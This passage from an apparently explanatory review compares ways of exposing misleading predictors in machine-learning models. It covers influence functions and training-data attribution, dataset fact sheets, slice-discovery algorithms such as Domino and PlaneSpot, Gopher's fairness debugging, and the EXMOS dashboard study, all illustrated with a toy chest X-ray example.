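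In the table, the 36 sick patients with both a tag and an opacity account for most of the association between tags and pneumonia. Because they are near copies of one another, deleting one moves the prediction by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so none would appear near the top of a list that ranks examples by this effect.

### Word overlap in language models

Some faults are easier to see in training examples than in highlighted words. In natural language inference, a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. It can do well by predicting "yes" whenever the sentences share many words, a pattern researchers call an *artifact* of the data. Word overlap is a relation between two sentences, so highlighting individual words may not reveal it, just as highlighting patches of a photograph does not reveal a sepia tone.

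Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, looked for this artifact in a BERT model they had trained on 10,000 sentence pairs. They tested it on 30 pairs from HANS, a diagnostic dataset in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the inference is valid only half the time. In one pair, the first sentence said that the manager was encouraged by the secretary, and the model correctly inferred that the secretary encouraged the manager. The most influential training pairs were about other subjects, but in all those shown in the paper, whether they supported or opposed the prediction, the two sentences shared words. One pair was the same sentence twice. The model may therefore have got the right answer from the overlap, without recognising that one sentence was the passive form of the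 other.

To measure the pattern, Han and colleagues plotted the influence of each training pair against its word overlap and fitted a quadratic curve. A U-shaped curve means overlap is high among both the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents of a prediction. The average curvature was about 3.3 for the HANS pairs and 0.65 for 50 ordinary pairs (both in thousandths), so the model seemed to depend less on overlap in ordinary text. When the researchers added "not" to the second sentence of valid HANS pairs, the curvature for overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53 and the curvature for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27. They concluded that the model detects both artifacts and that the two compete.

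The curvature was almost the same when the model accepted the inference (3.28) as when it rejected it (3.30). Han and colleagues infer that the model still detected the overlap when it answered "no". But every HANS pair has complete overlap, so another possible explanation is that influence scores favour training examples that resemble the test case in any way, even one that doesn't affect the answer. Han and colleagues say that finding an artifact among the influential examples is necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that the model exploited it. In the X-ray example, both the tag and the clear lungs are most common at the two ends of the ranking, but only the tag is misleading.

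The measure also requires someone to name the artifact in advance, and earlier researchers had already suggested word overlap. Reading the influential examples might help users notice an artifact they had not suspected, but Han and colleagues did not test this. They left the study of how people interpret such explanations to future work.

### What developers asked for

Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, asked potential users what they would want from these methods. They first interviewed six model developers and four people who used models built by others, in fields such as health care and autonomous vehicles. None of the ten had heard of training data attribution. The model users had little interest in training data or no time to look into it, while the developers considered it central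 to their work and blamed it for most of their models' faults. The researchers therefore concentrated on developers.

In the second part, 31 people who had experience developing models worked with a mock-up of a debugging tool. It showed them a misclassified bird photograph and a wrong credit decision, each with relevant training examples. They could choose whether the tool showed the examples that would most change the result if deleted, if relabelled or if given extra weight. They could also choose how to measure the change and how many examples to see, from one to ten.

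Most research on training data attribution estimates the effect of deleting a single example, but the participants wanted groups of examples. In 64% of the trials they chose ten, the maximum, and nobody ever chose fewer than three. They said a group gave them a better overview of the error and let them check their theory about its cause. They disagreed on what to do with the examples. Of their choices, 39% were for extra weighting, 38% for deletion and 23% for relabelling. These choices tended to depend on what they thought had gone wrong. Someone who blamed a lack of variety, for instance, usually wanted to add more data. They also asked for explanations reliable enough to act on, including some assurance that correcting one error would not make the model worse elsewhere. A few wanted to trace a group of similar errors at once, which would suit a search for a misleading predictor.

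The study recorded preferences from a small sample, recruited largely through personal contacts and social media, and did not measure whether any setting helped people find a fault. Participants also started from predictions they knew to be wrong, and a developer who examines only errors may take a long time to find a misleading predictor.

The evidence here only indirectly supports the claim that people reason easily from cases. Several interviewees said they would look for training cases similar to the one in question. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), an interview study from the same research group, found that practitioners generally liked the idea of learning about a model through its training data, but people can like an explanation without drawing the right conclusion from it.

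### How reliable the estimates are

The reliability that developers demand is hard to achieve in deep networks. Influence functions are guaranteed to be accurate only when the loss has a single lowest point and training has reached it, and neither condition normally holds for a neural network. Koh and Liang nonetheless found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes in loss for an image network that had not finished training. However, that network had only 2,616 parameters, and the figure covers only the 100 most influential examples for one test image. On a network with 240,000 parameters, Pruthi and colleagues found a lot of noise in the influence scores, which they attributed to the tiny effect of leaving out any one example. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that, in modern networks, the effect of removing one example may not be statistically distinguishable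 from the variation between training runs. If so, even exact retraining would not give a developer a dependable list of influential examples.

The evidence is more favourable for large groups of examples. Han and colleagues ranked the training pairs for each test case, deleted the top-ranked tenth and retrained BERT. The model's confidence in its prediction fell by an average of 11.6%, while deleting a random tenth changed it by 0.1%. For a model that judged whether film reviews were positive, confidence fell by 6.0% and 1.7% respectively. This is good evidence that the rankings reflect real influence on predictions. However, a tenth of the training set is 1,000 examples, and a user would look at perhaps ten of them.

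Adding up individual scores is not a safe way to estimate the effect of a group. In the X-ray example, a linear estimate of the kind that influence functions provide is very accurate for one deletion, predicting a 67.0% chance of pneumonia when the true figure is 66.9%. If all nine tagged patients with clear lungs are deleted, it predicts 47%, but the true figure is 18%. Koh and Liang recognised this limitation and left open the question of how all the patients from a particular hospital affect a model, which is what a user would need to know about the hospital tag. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) describes later work that found a surprisingly strong correlation between the predicted and actual effects of groups, though mainly for linear classifiers. Estimates can correlate well with the true effects and still be far too small, as in the X-ray example.

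Some errors rank particular kinds of training example too high. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that outliers with very large gradients can get exaggerated scores. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that influence functions that start from a single test case can favour training texts with similar syntax over those with similar meaning.

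*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used influence estimates to find the training documents responsible for a small language model's toxic output. Removing the top-ranked tenth of the documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at ordinary language. The estimates had given high scores to toxic passages, but also to common function words and to unusual words in harmless text, so a person reading the top-ranked documents might have found much of the list baffling. When the researchers scored individual words and word fragments, corrected for the irrelevant words and penalised about 2% of the text during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. The influence estimates did contain the information needed to reduce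 toxicity, but extracting it took much more analysis.

Different attribution methods also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, each adapted to five tasks. The methods used four sources of information: gradients (including influence functions and a method like TracIn), the model's internal values, text similarity as judged by a separate model, and shared words. Methods that used different sources generally agreed little, and the rankings from gradient methods and text similarity had a negligible correlation.

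Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier test, using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods that used the same source. For methods with different sources, it exceeded 65% only when one relied on shared words and the other on text similarity. High accuracy does not prove that two methods agree, because the test fits a separate weight for every case, so a reversed ranking would count as perfectly predictable. This matters for influence functions and the simpler gradient methods, which did well on the test although their full rankings hardly correlated.

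A user would see the differences between these methods. Methods based on shared words often selected documents with the same instruction template. Methods based on gradients, internal values or text similarity sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, which have little in common except that neither involves solving a task. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the methods capture different kinds of influence and that a full account may need several of them. That is plausible, but a user would then have several lists and no obvious way to choose between them.

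Many users could not produce any of these lists, because every method needs the training data and TracIn also needs checkpoints from training. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) consider the common case where someone has only the finished model, without the training algorithm or any record of training. They propose training the model further to measure how sensitive it is to particular examples, which still requires the examples.

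It is unclear whether anyone has tested if these methods help people find a bias in a language model. The studies by Han and colleagues and by Schoenegger and Roth had no participants. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, participants worked on bird photographs and credit decisions, and their task was to choose an explanation rather than find a bias. A study of blinded users, discussed later, tested influence functions, but with an image classifier.

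## The case for describing the training set and the groups where the model fails

Influential examples explain one prediction at a time, and a developer can read many of them without seeing what they have in common. A summary covers many cases, so it may expose a misleading predictor that looks harmless in any single case. It can describe the training set, including where the data came from and whom it includes, or report how often the model is wrong about particular groups.

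### A fact sheet about the training data

Developers sometimes document datasets for each other with "datasheets", standard lists of questions about a dataset's origins, contents and intended uses. Anik and Bunt adapted the idea for people who use the finished system. Their prototype gives questions and answers in five categories: collection (including the sample size and who labelled the data), demographics, recommended usage, potential issues and general information.

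Anik and Bunt first showed an early version of their explanations of training data to 17 people, only two of whom were experts in machine learning. Nine of the 17 did not know that such systems could have fairness problems, and one reasoned that a computer program should be fair because computers are accurate. All 17 liked the idea of explanations about training data, and 16 thought it could affect their trust in a system. One of the experts worried that a list of a dataset's problems would prompt complaints whether or not the system was unfair. After these interviews, they lengthened most of the answers and dropped three questions, such as who had funded the dataset, because participants had not found them useful.

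In the main study, 27 people read explanations for four hypothetical systems. Nine had experience of machine learning, eight had a background in computing or engineering, and ten had neither. The explanations for a system that advises on bail and one that recognises facial expressions contained obvious red flags: small samples, unbalanced demographics and known problems with the data. The explanations for a university admissions system and one that identifies speakers described fairly balanced data. Participants then rated each system. These are the median ratings:

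| Rating (possible range) | Balanced data | Data with red flags |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (6 to 42) | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| Fairness (4 to 28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.0 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and expertise had no significant effect on any rating. In interviews, 18 participants named demographics as the most influential part of the explanation, and 21 said the explanations helped them judge fairness at least somewhat.

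The study measured participants' perceptions of the systems. It did not test whether they could find a planted fault, and it used no trained models. The explanations stated the red flags openly, so participants mainly had to read them and react. No group rated the systems without explanations. Anik and Bunt acknowledge the lack of behavioural data as a key limitation. Their results do show that people with little technical background will read a description of training data and lower their opinion of a system when it reveals problems with the data, which is a reasonable goal for a fact sheet.

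The interviews also show how easily people draw conclusions about the model from the data. One expert noticed that most applicants in the admissions data were from Canada and concluded that the model would be biased towards Canadian students. The model might have that bias, but it might also treat everyone alike, or be less accurate for other students without favouring either group. Three other experts said they could not judge fairness without knowing which factors affected the system's decisions.

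Favourable information about the training data can also mislead people. Five participants said that simply having an explanation increased their trust. In an experiment with 597 people, *Communicating and Combating Algorithmic Bias* (2024) found that signs of racial diversity in the training data or among its labellers raised expectations of fairness and were associated with more trust. The study attributes this to a mental shortcut in which people take representative data as a sign of a fair system. However, a diverse training set can still contain a misleading predictor.

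### Balanced totals in the X-ray data

The training set in the toy X-ray example would look exemplary on a fact sheet. Half of the 100 patients have pneumonia and half are healthy. Half of the images have a tag, so if the tag identifies one of two hospitals, each hospital supplied 50 patients. The problem appears only when someone counts the tag and the diagnosis together:

| | Pneumonia | Healthy |
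|---|---|---|
| Tag | 45 | 5 |
| No tag | 5 | 45 |

Of the 50 tagged images, 45 show pneumonia, which would alert anyone who knows that tags have nothing to do with the lungs. But someone first has to record which images have tags and think to compare the tags with the diagnoses. Even then, the counts don't show whether the model uses the tags, because they would be the same for a model trained with the tags cropped out.

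People may overlook this kind of pairing even when it is complete. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) asked laypeople to assess the training data of a system that recognises emotions. According to Penn State, where the researchers work, the data used only white faces for happy emotions and only Black faces for unhappy ones. Most participants did not notice unless they belonged to the negatively portrayed group. Participants instead judged bias by how the system performed for different races. If people naturally judge bias this way, showing them where the model fails may be more useful than showing them what it learned from.

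### Error rates by slice

Suppose that the X-ray model makes predictions for 100 new patients with the same characteristics as the training set. It is right about 90 of them. A slice report divides them into groups and gives the number of errors in each. The last column shows the errors of a second model, trained on the same patients with the tags cropped out:

| Slice | Patients | Errors with tags visible | Errors with tags cropped out |
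|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tag | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| Sick, no tag | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Healthy, tag | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Healthy, no tag | 45 | 0 | 9 |

The first model is wrong about all five healthy patients with tags and all five sick patients without them, even though its average accuracy is 90%. The second model is wrong about 20% of every group, so it is less accurate overall, but its errors don't depend on the tag. The slice report shows this difference between the models, while a table of the training data does not. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the first model's errors, even with groups of only five patients. If its true error rate on healthy tagged patients were 10%, it would get all five wrong only once in 100,000 tries.

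The report is this clear only because it uses the right groups. If it compared all tagged patients with all untagged patients, both groups would have an error rate of 10%. A radiologist might instead divide the patients by diagnosis and by whether their lungs show an opacity, the real sign of disease. The model misclassifies 4 of the 40 sick patients with an opacity, 1 of the 10 sick patients without one, 1 of the 10 healthy patients with one and 4 of the 40 healthy patients without one. Every group has an error rate of 10%, so the model would appear to work equally well for everybody.

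### How algorithms find slices

Hospitals may not record which images have tags, and developers can't list every attribute that might matter. *Slice discovery* algorithms look for groups with many errors, called slices, without being given the groups in advance. They usually work on held-out data, which the model did not see in training. A network may classify almost all of its training examples correctly, so its errors there would reveal little. The user therefore usually sees where the model fails on new cases, but not the training set.

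Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed one of the best-known algorithms. Their standard example is a model that detects collapsed lungs by looking for the chest drains used to treat them, and so misses patients who have not yet been treated. Domino works in three steps:

1. It converts each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. For ordinary photographs, Domino uses CLIP, a separate model that has learned to place pictures near text that describes them.
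2. It groups the images with a mixture model, which treats each slice as a cloud of points in the embedding space.
3. It describes each slice by averaging the embeddings of its images, subtracting the average for the most common class among them, and choosing the phrase whose embedding best matches what remains.

The second step also takes the model's errors into account. The algorithm looks for the slices that maximise

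Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here j is a slice, and zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, true label and predicted label of image i. If γ were zero, the algorithm would group images by appearance alone. A larger γ makes images in a slice more likely to have the same true label and the same predicted label, so images of healthy patients whom the model labels sick tend to end up in the same slice.

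*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which uses the classifier's own internal values instead of a separate model's embedding. PlaneSpot compresses these values to two dimensions, because clusters are generally easier to find in fewer dimensions, and adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third. It then fits a mixture model and ranks the resulting clusters by error rate times number of errors, which favours large, badly classified groups.

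To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings from photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one known slice on which a model did badly. Domino found 36% of the slices, while no earlier method found more than 23%. Each slice was rare in the training data, had unreliable labels, or broke a correlation that the model had learned. Only the last cause involves a misleading predictor, and finding a slice does not show which cause is responsible. A user who learns that a model does badly on photographs taken at night might need to collect more of them, correct their labels, or find out what the model relies on in daylight photographs.

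For correlation slices in photographs, a much simpler method, sorting the images by their true and predicted labels, did better than Domino's mixture model. This can work without clustering because, as in the X-ray example, the false alarms are exactly the healthy patients with tags and the missed cases are exactly the sick patients without them. A user would still have to notice what the five images in each group share.

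With trained models on photographs, using the classifier's own internal values as the embedding was nearly 15 percentage points worse than using CLIP in average precision (the share of a slice's ten leading images that belonged to the known group). The gap was much smaller for correlation slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that a model relying on a cue will probably represent that cue internally. An algorithm like PlaneSpot may therefore be at less of a disadvantage when searching for misleading predictors than for faults in general.

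### What people conclude from a slice

An algorithm can find a real weakness in a model and still leave its user with a false belief. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students who had intermediate knowledge of machine learning. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on photographs from MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and did not plant any faults. They investigated when the network failed to detect five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). For each kind, they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, four random samples of photographs in which the network missed the object, making 60 slices in all.

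Each participant saw 12 slices, including some from each method, without knowing which method had produced them. Each slice appeared as a grid of 20 photographs with the errors outlined in red, and participants could also see an overview of typical photographs of the object. For each slice, they described a group where they thought the network did badly, marked the photographs that fitted their description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three people saw each slice, which produced 180 hypotheses.

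Johnson and colleagues then tested the hypotheses, which most earlier evaluations had not done. They used CLIP to retrieve photographs resembling each description and checked the matches by hand. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the 180 hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a sample of typical photographs of the object.

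| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Photographs matching the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors at producing correct hypotheses. With roughly 45 hypotheses per method, the study could easily have been too small to detect a moderate benefit from PlaneSpot. Participants found the slices from both algorithms significantly easier to describe than random errors, but about half of the hypotheses they formed from PlaneSpot's slices were wrong.

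The percentages depend on how Johnson and colleagues checked the hypotheses. CLIP tends to retrieve clear views of an object. The network recognised broccoli in 88% of the photographs that CLIP ranked as most typical, but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. They therefore compared one retrieved sample with another. When they compared against all photographs of the object instead, fewer hypotheses counted as correct, but their main findings held. Domino also uses CLIP to form its slices, so the check may have favoured it somewhat.

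Johnson and colleagues found almost no relationship between whether a slice is *coherent*, meaning that its images mostly fit a single description, and whether it reveals a real weakness. Earlier researchers had often assumed that coherent slices do. The rank correlation between the number of matching photographs and the size of the drop in accuracy was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched a participant's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on the two algorithms.

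The likely reason is that the algorithms favour images the model gets wrong. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right about 90% of photographs of zebras with people. An algorithm could return only the 10% that the classifier gets wrong. The user would see a coherent set of photographs, all misclassified, and conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people.

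The same thing could happen with the X-rays. Suppose an algorithm returns the four misclassified healthy patients who have a tag and clear lungs. One user might describe the group as "healthy patients with clear lungs" and another as "healthy patients with a tag". Both descriptions fit all four images. However, the model correctly classifies 36 of the 40 healthy patients with clear lungs, which is no worse than its average, and misclassifies every healthy patient with a tag. The users can't tell from the slice alone which description is correct. They would have to look at healthy patients whom the model classified correctly, most of whom have clear lungs and none of whom have a tag.

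This ambiguity may also explain why participants disagreed so often. All three people who saw a slice gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. They agreed, for instance, that one slice showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could treat differing descriptions as competing hypotheses and test them. They also recommend tools that retrieve counter-evidence, such as images that fit the user's description but contradict the conclusion. Several participants had asked to see more photographs to check their descriptions.

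The participants were students working with everyday photographs, and a radiologist might have done better with X-rays. But the task was easier than finding a misleading predictor, because participants had to say only where the network failed, not why. "Broccoli on pizza" may be a correct answer, but it doesn't show whether the network relies on the vegetable's usual surroundings or does poorly on small pieces.

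### Groups described in words

Newer methods make more use of language. *HiBug2* (2025) contrasts two approaches. "Slice-then-tag" methods, such as Domino, cluster the errors and then look for a description. "Tag-then-slice" methods label every image with attributes and then search for combinations with high error rates. Tag-then-slice should avoid the zebra problem, because it can calculate an error rate over every image that fits the description, including those the model got right. But it depends on the quality of the labels, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of attributes. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, there are 32,480 groups that combine three of them, and some would have high error rates by chance.

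Words can also describe something that is missing, which a heatmap does badly. *LADDER* (2024), a method that uses language to find slices, defines an error slice as the images of a class that lack some attribute and have a much higher error rate than the class as a whole. Its example is patients with a collapsed lung but no chest tube. A person looking at 20 of their X-rays might never think of the missing tube, but would easily understand the phrase "no chest tube". A description in words would also help with the five sick patients whose X-rays have no tag.

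*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with hypotheses about situations in which an object detector might fail, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A language model generates some of these hypotheses, and others come from captions of the images. A second model, which handles both images and text, scores how well each object or region fits each hypothesis. The software keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more common as the fit improves. Because the regions include correct detections as well as errors, this is close to the check that Johnson and colleagues carried out by hand. On a benchmark of weaknesses that three computer-vision researchers had defined, an average of 73% of the top ten results were correct, compared with 63% for the best competing method.

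The software slides a window along the scores and uses the steepest upward trend it finds, even if the window contains as few as five cases. This is questionable because, with many hypotheses and many windows, some steep trends will be accidental. The researchers also tried a stricter version that requires a statistically significant correlation. In both versions, the benchmark measures agreement with experts' lists of weaknesses, and users could still misinterpret a correct result.

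Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that Domino and similar methods use a separate language model to write descriptions, which may have little to do with how the classifier works. They add that the language model may bring its own biases. Eyuboglu and colleagues had raised the related concern that Domino might be less likely to identify certain under-represented groups as ones the classifier treats badly, because its embeddings come from images and text on the web.

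To avoid the problem, Konforti and colleagues use a *concept bottleneck model*, a network that first predicts concepts such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" and then bases its diagnosis on those predictions. Their software finds the concepts whose values most affect the wrong predictions, clusters the errors by those concepts, and names each cluster after the concepts that best account for its members. The names therefore refer to concepts the network uses, which brings the method close to a model-centric explanation. Konforti and colleagues report that their method outperforms others at recovering known biases.

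This solution only works for networks with a concept bottleneck, and somebody has to supply or generate the list of concepts. A hospital tag missing from the list could not appear in a slice's name. The software also clusters only the errors, so a slice named "dark skin, asymmetry" shows that some of the network's errors share those features, but the user would still need to check how often the network is right about other patients with the same features.

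Some researchers keep a person involved in forming the groups. *VISLIX* (2025), an interactive tool for examining image models, combines visual exploration with text searches, partly because verbal descriptions tend to be general and miss subtler errors. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to models that detect toxic comments, which may do badly on comments about a particular demographic group. The software picks out errors that may belong together, and a person confirms whether they do. For several groups, it achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available information about which errors belonged to the group. This could save a lot of work, but people had already defined these groups. Someone who has no idea what the errors have in common may find it much harder to judge whether they belong together.

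### Tracing unfairness back to the training set

Slices of held-out data show whom a model treats badly, but not which training data caused it. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, address the cause. Their system, Gopher, searches for groups of training examples whose removal would make the model less biased, and describes each group with a short rule. Bias here might mean the gap between men's and women's chances of a favourable prediction. A group's *responsibility* is the share of the bias that disappears when the model learns without it:

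responsibility = (original bias − bias without the group) / original bias

Training a new model for every possible group would take far too long, so Gopher estimates the effect of removing each group. It uses a second-order version of influence functions that accounts for the relationships among the removed examples, because adding up the influence of individual examples can badly underestimate a group's effect. It also considers only groups that fit a simple rule, because this narrows the search and people understand a rule more easily than a long list of examples.

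Pradhan and colleagues tested Gopher on German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 bank customers. A logistic regression model trained on it favoured older people. Gopher's top explanation for this bias was the group of women aged 45 or over, who made up 5% of the training data. Removing them reduced the bias by 55.2%. The second explanation was men of the same age who had duly repaid all their credit. They made up 6.25% of the data and accounted for 35.8% of the bias. Most people in these groups had the label "low credit risk".

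These results identify the records that cause the model to favour older customers, but they do not show that the records are wrong. Those customers may have been good risks. Deleting their records would make the model's predictions more equal but leave it with less information about older women, much as deleting correctly labelled X-rays damaged the toy model. Pradhan and colleagues say only that the groups may contain errors and deserve attention.

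Their example of what feature attributions leave out comes from Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model wrongly predicts a low income for an unmarried woman with a degree. LIME or SHAP would show that her sex and marital status contributed most to the prediction, but not why the model learned to use them. Gopher identifies groups of training examples, such as husbands who work for the federal government for less than 40 hours a week. The model learned to use sex and marital status because the dataset gives household income for married people, and more of the married people in it are men, so being a married man appears to go with a high income.

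This is a good argument for looking at the data, because the fault lies in how the dataset records income, and examining the model alone would not reveal it. However, Gopher's rule does not mention household income either, and researchers already knew about the problem from earlier studies of the dataset. A developer who did not know would have to ask why these particular husbands mattered and then investigate how the survey had recorded their earnings. The rule does give the developer a starting point, which a high attribution score for sex would not.

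Gopher was less successful with neural networks. On Adult, its top three groups accounted for 12.0%, 11.0% and 6.0% of the bias of a network with one layer of ten units. Its estimates fell far short of the true effects. One rule, "married", would have removed almost all of the bias, but it covered about 47% of the data, so Gopher ranked it too low to report. The rules can also use only recorded attributes, such as age or marital status. In a collection of X-rays, Gopher could single out the patients from one hospital only if the dataset recorded where each image came from.

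## The case for showing data and model together

A description of the training data shows which associations a model could have learned, and a model-centric explanation is meant to show which of those the model uses. Advocates of hybrid explanations conclude that users need both. For each predictor in the toy X-ray example, a hybrid display could show a radiologist how many of the patients with that predictor are sick and how much its presence adds to the log-odds of pneumonia.

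| Predictor and model | Patients with it who are sick | Score when present |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, model trained on whole images | 45 of 50 | +2.20 |
| Tag, model trained with tags cropped out | 45 of 50 | 0 |
| Opacity, either model | 40 of 50 | +1.39 |

The first two rows have the same counts, so only the scores show which model uses the tag. The counts help explain how the first model learned to treat a hospital tag as evidence of disease, and they suggest a remedy, such as collecting X-rays of more healthy patients with tags. But the third row looks much like the first, so the radiologist still has to know which of the two predictors is a real sign of disease.

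The training data could also help when an image lacks the tag and so gives a heatmap nothing to highlight, because half of the training images have the tag.

### Three dashboards for a diabetes model

*EXMOS*, the 2024 study of healthcare experts, most directly compares the two kinds of explanation with a hybrid of both. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a system that lets people with no training in machine learning improve a model by editing its training data. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used eight predictors, such as glucose level, body mass index and age, to predict diabetes, and was correct for about 80% of the test patients. The data came from 768 Pima women. The researchers chose this dataset for its faults, which include outliers, a shortage of diabetic patients and an implausible number of zeros among the measurements.

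Each participant saw one of three dashboards. The data dashboard listed unusual patterns in the training data, plotted the distribution of each predictor and rated the overall quality of the data as good, moderate or poor. The model dashboard showed the main decision rules for predicting diabetes and ranked the predictors by their average SHAP scores. The hybrid dashboard contained all five displays. None of the dashboards explained predictions for individual patients.

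In the main study, 70 healthcare workers had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy as far as they could. Most were in their twenties, and all had experience of caring for people with diabetes. They could remove a predictor, set upper and lower limits on its values, or accept automated corrections for problems such as outliers. After each change, the system retrained the model and updated the dashboard. Participants could try as many changes as they liked, and finished by switching to the version with the highest accuracy. These are the reported results:

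| | Data | Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 27 | 18 |
| Participants who improved the model | 59.25% | 40% | 88.8% |
| Manual attempts that raised accuracy | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Automated attempts that raised accuracy | 43% | 34% | 59% |

Bhattacharya and colleagues report that hybrid users were significantly more accurate than data users (p = 0.004) and model users (p = 0.001). Data users and model users did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.102). Hybrid users also reported a significantly higher workload. The groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the system, in how well they thought they understood it, or in their scores on a test of understanding.

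The researchers then interviewed 30 other healthcare workers, ten for each dashboard, to find out why the explanations did or didn't help. Sixteen considered global model-centric explanations insufficient on their own or hard to act on. They tended to use their medical knowledge to judge how important a predictor was, so the model's ranking gave them little reason to change anything. One noticed that accuracy had risen after an edit but could not see why. Fourteen said data-centric explanations helped them understand how the system had changed after an edit.

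One interviewee came close to detecting a misleading predictor. This person noticed the large number of zeros and suspected a problem with the system rather than the patients. A nurse would know that a living patient cannot have a blood pressure or body mass index of zero, but a ranking of predictors by importance would not reveal the zeros. Still, finding an error in the records is different from finding a misleading predictor whose values are all correct.

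### What the accuracy gains show

Participants were trying to raise accuracy, and the study did not measure whether they found a misleading or biased predictor. Raising accuracy can conflict with removing such a predictor. Suppose a radiologist uses the same editing tools on the toy X-ray data, recognises that the tag is misleading and removes it. Accuracy on familiar patients falls from 90% to 80%, so the edit counts as a failure, while removing the opacity, the only real sign of disease, would leave accuracy at 90%.

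Some of the gains may come from luck rather than a better model. Participants saw the test accuracy after every attempt and kept their best result, and any increase over the starting value counted as an improvement. If the researchers set aside a fifth of the patients for testing, one more correct prediction would have added about 0.65 percentage points. After several attempts, some users would get an increase of that size by chance.

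The paper also leaves unclear whether the limits participants set on the training data applied to the test patients. If they did, a user could raise accuracy by excluding the difficult cases. In the X-ray data, keeping only patients with both a tag and an opacity would leave 36 sick patients and one healthy one. A model that always predicted "pneumonia" would then be 97% accurate.

These problems would have affected all three groups, so they don't by themselves explain why the hybrid group did best. The hybrid dashboard may have helped because it combined two kinds of explanation, or because it contained more information. Hybrid users also spent significantly longer on their dashboard. Comparing it with a dashboard that had as much information but only one kind of explanation would help to separate these possibilities. The editing screens also showed everyone the distribution of each predictor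 and described problems with the data, so users of the model dashboard saw some data-centric explanations too.

Dropouts could also have made the hybrid group's results look better. The researchers randomly assigned 92 people to the dashboards, then excluded 22 who had not answered all the questions or completed the tasks. If each dashboard started with about 31 people, the hybrid group lost about 13 and the others about 6 and 4. Some of the people missing from the hybrid group may have found its dashboard, the busiest of the three, too much, and they might have done badly if they had finished.

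No group edited the data without seeing explanations. A nurse who knows which measurements matter in diabetes might improve the model with the editing tools alone, so the study can't show how much any of the dashboards helped.

The evidence for hybrid users' advantage over data users may be weaker than reported. The paper gives a p-value of 0.004, but its test statistic (U = 142.5) corresponds to about 0.04 for groups of 25 and 18. That would miss the threshold of 0.0167, which the researchers had set because they were making three comparisons. The evidence for hybrid users' advantage over model users is stronger.

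The percentages for the other two groups don't match the group sizes. No whole number of people is 59.25% of 25 or 40% of 27, but 16 out of 27 is 59.26% and 10 out of 25 is 40%. Either the group sizes or the percentages may have been swapped. The workload results fit the group sizes as printed, so it could well be the percentages, in which case more model users than data users improved the model. Since the difference in accuracy was not significant anyway, *EXMOS* gives little reason to rank either kind of explanation above the other.

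Other papers from the project make stronger claims. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies*, credit the hybrid with the best results for trust and understanding, although the tests found no significant difference in either. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2024), in *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI*, write that combined explanations allow experts to identify potentially misleading and biased predictors. *EXMOS* did not test this, though it may be true. The study does support the claim that healthcare workers can use a crowded hybrid dashboard to raise a model's accuracy, though it takes more effort, and that they probably do this better than with a model dashboard alone.

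### Correcting a model through its explanations

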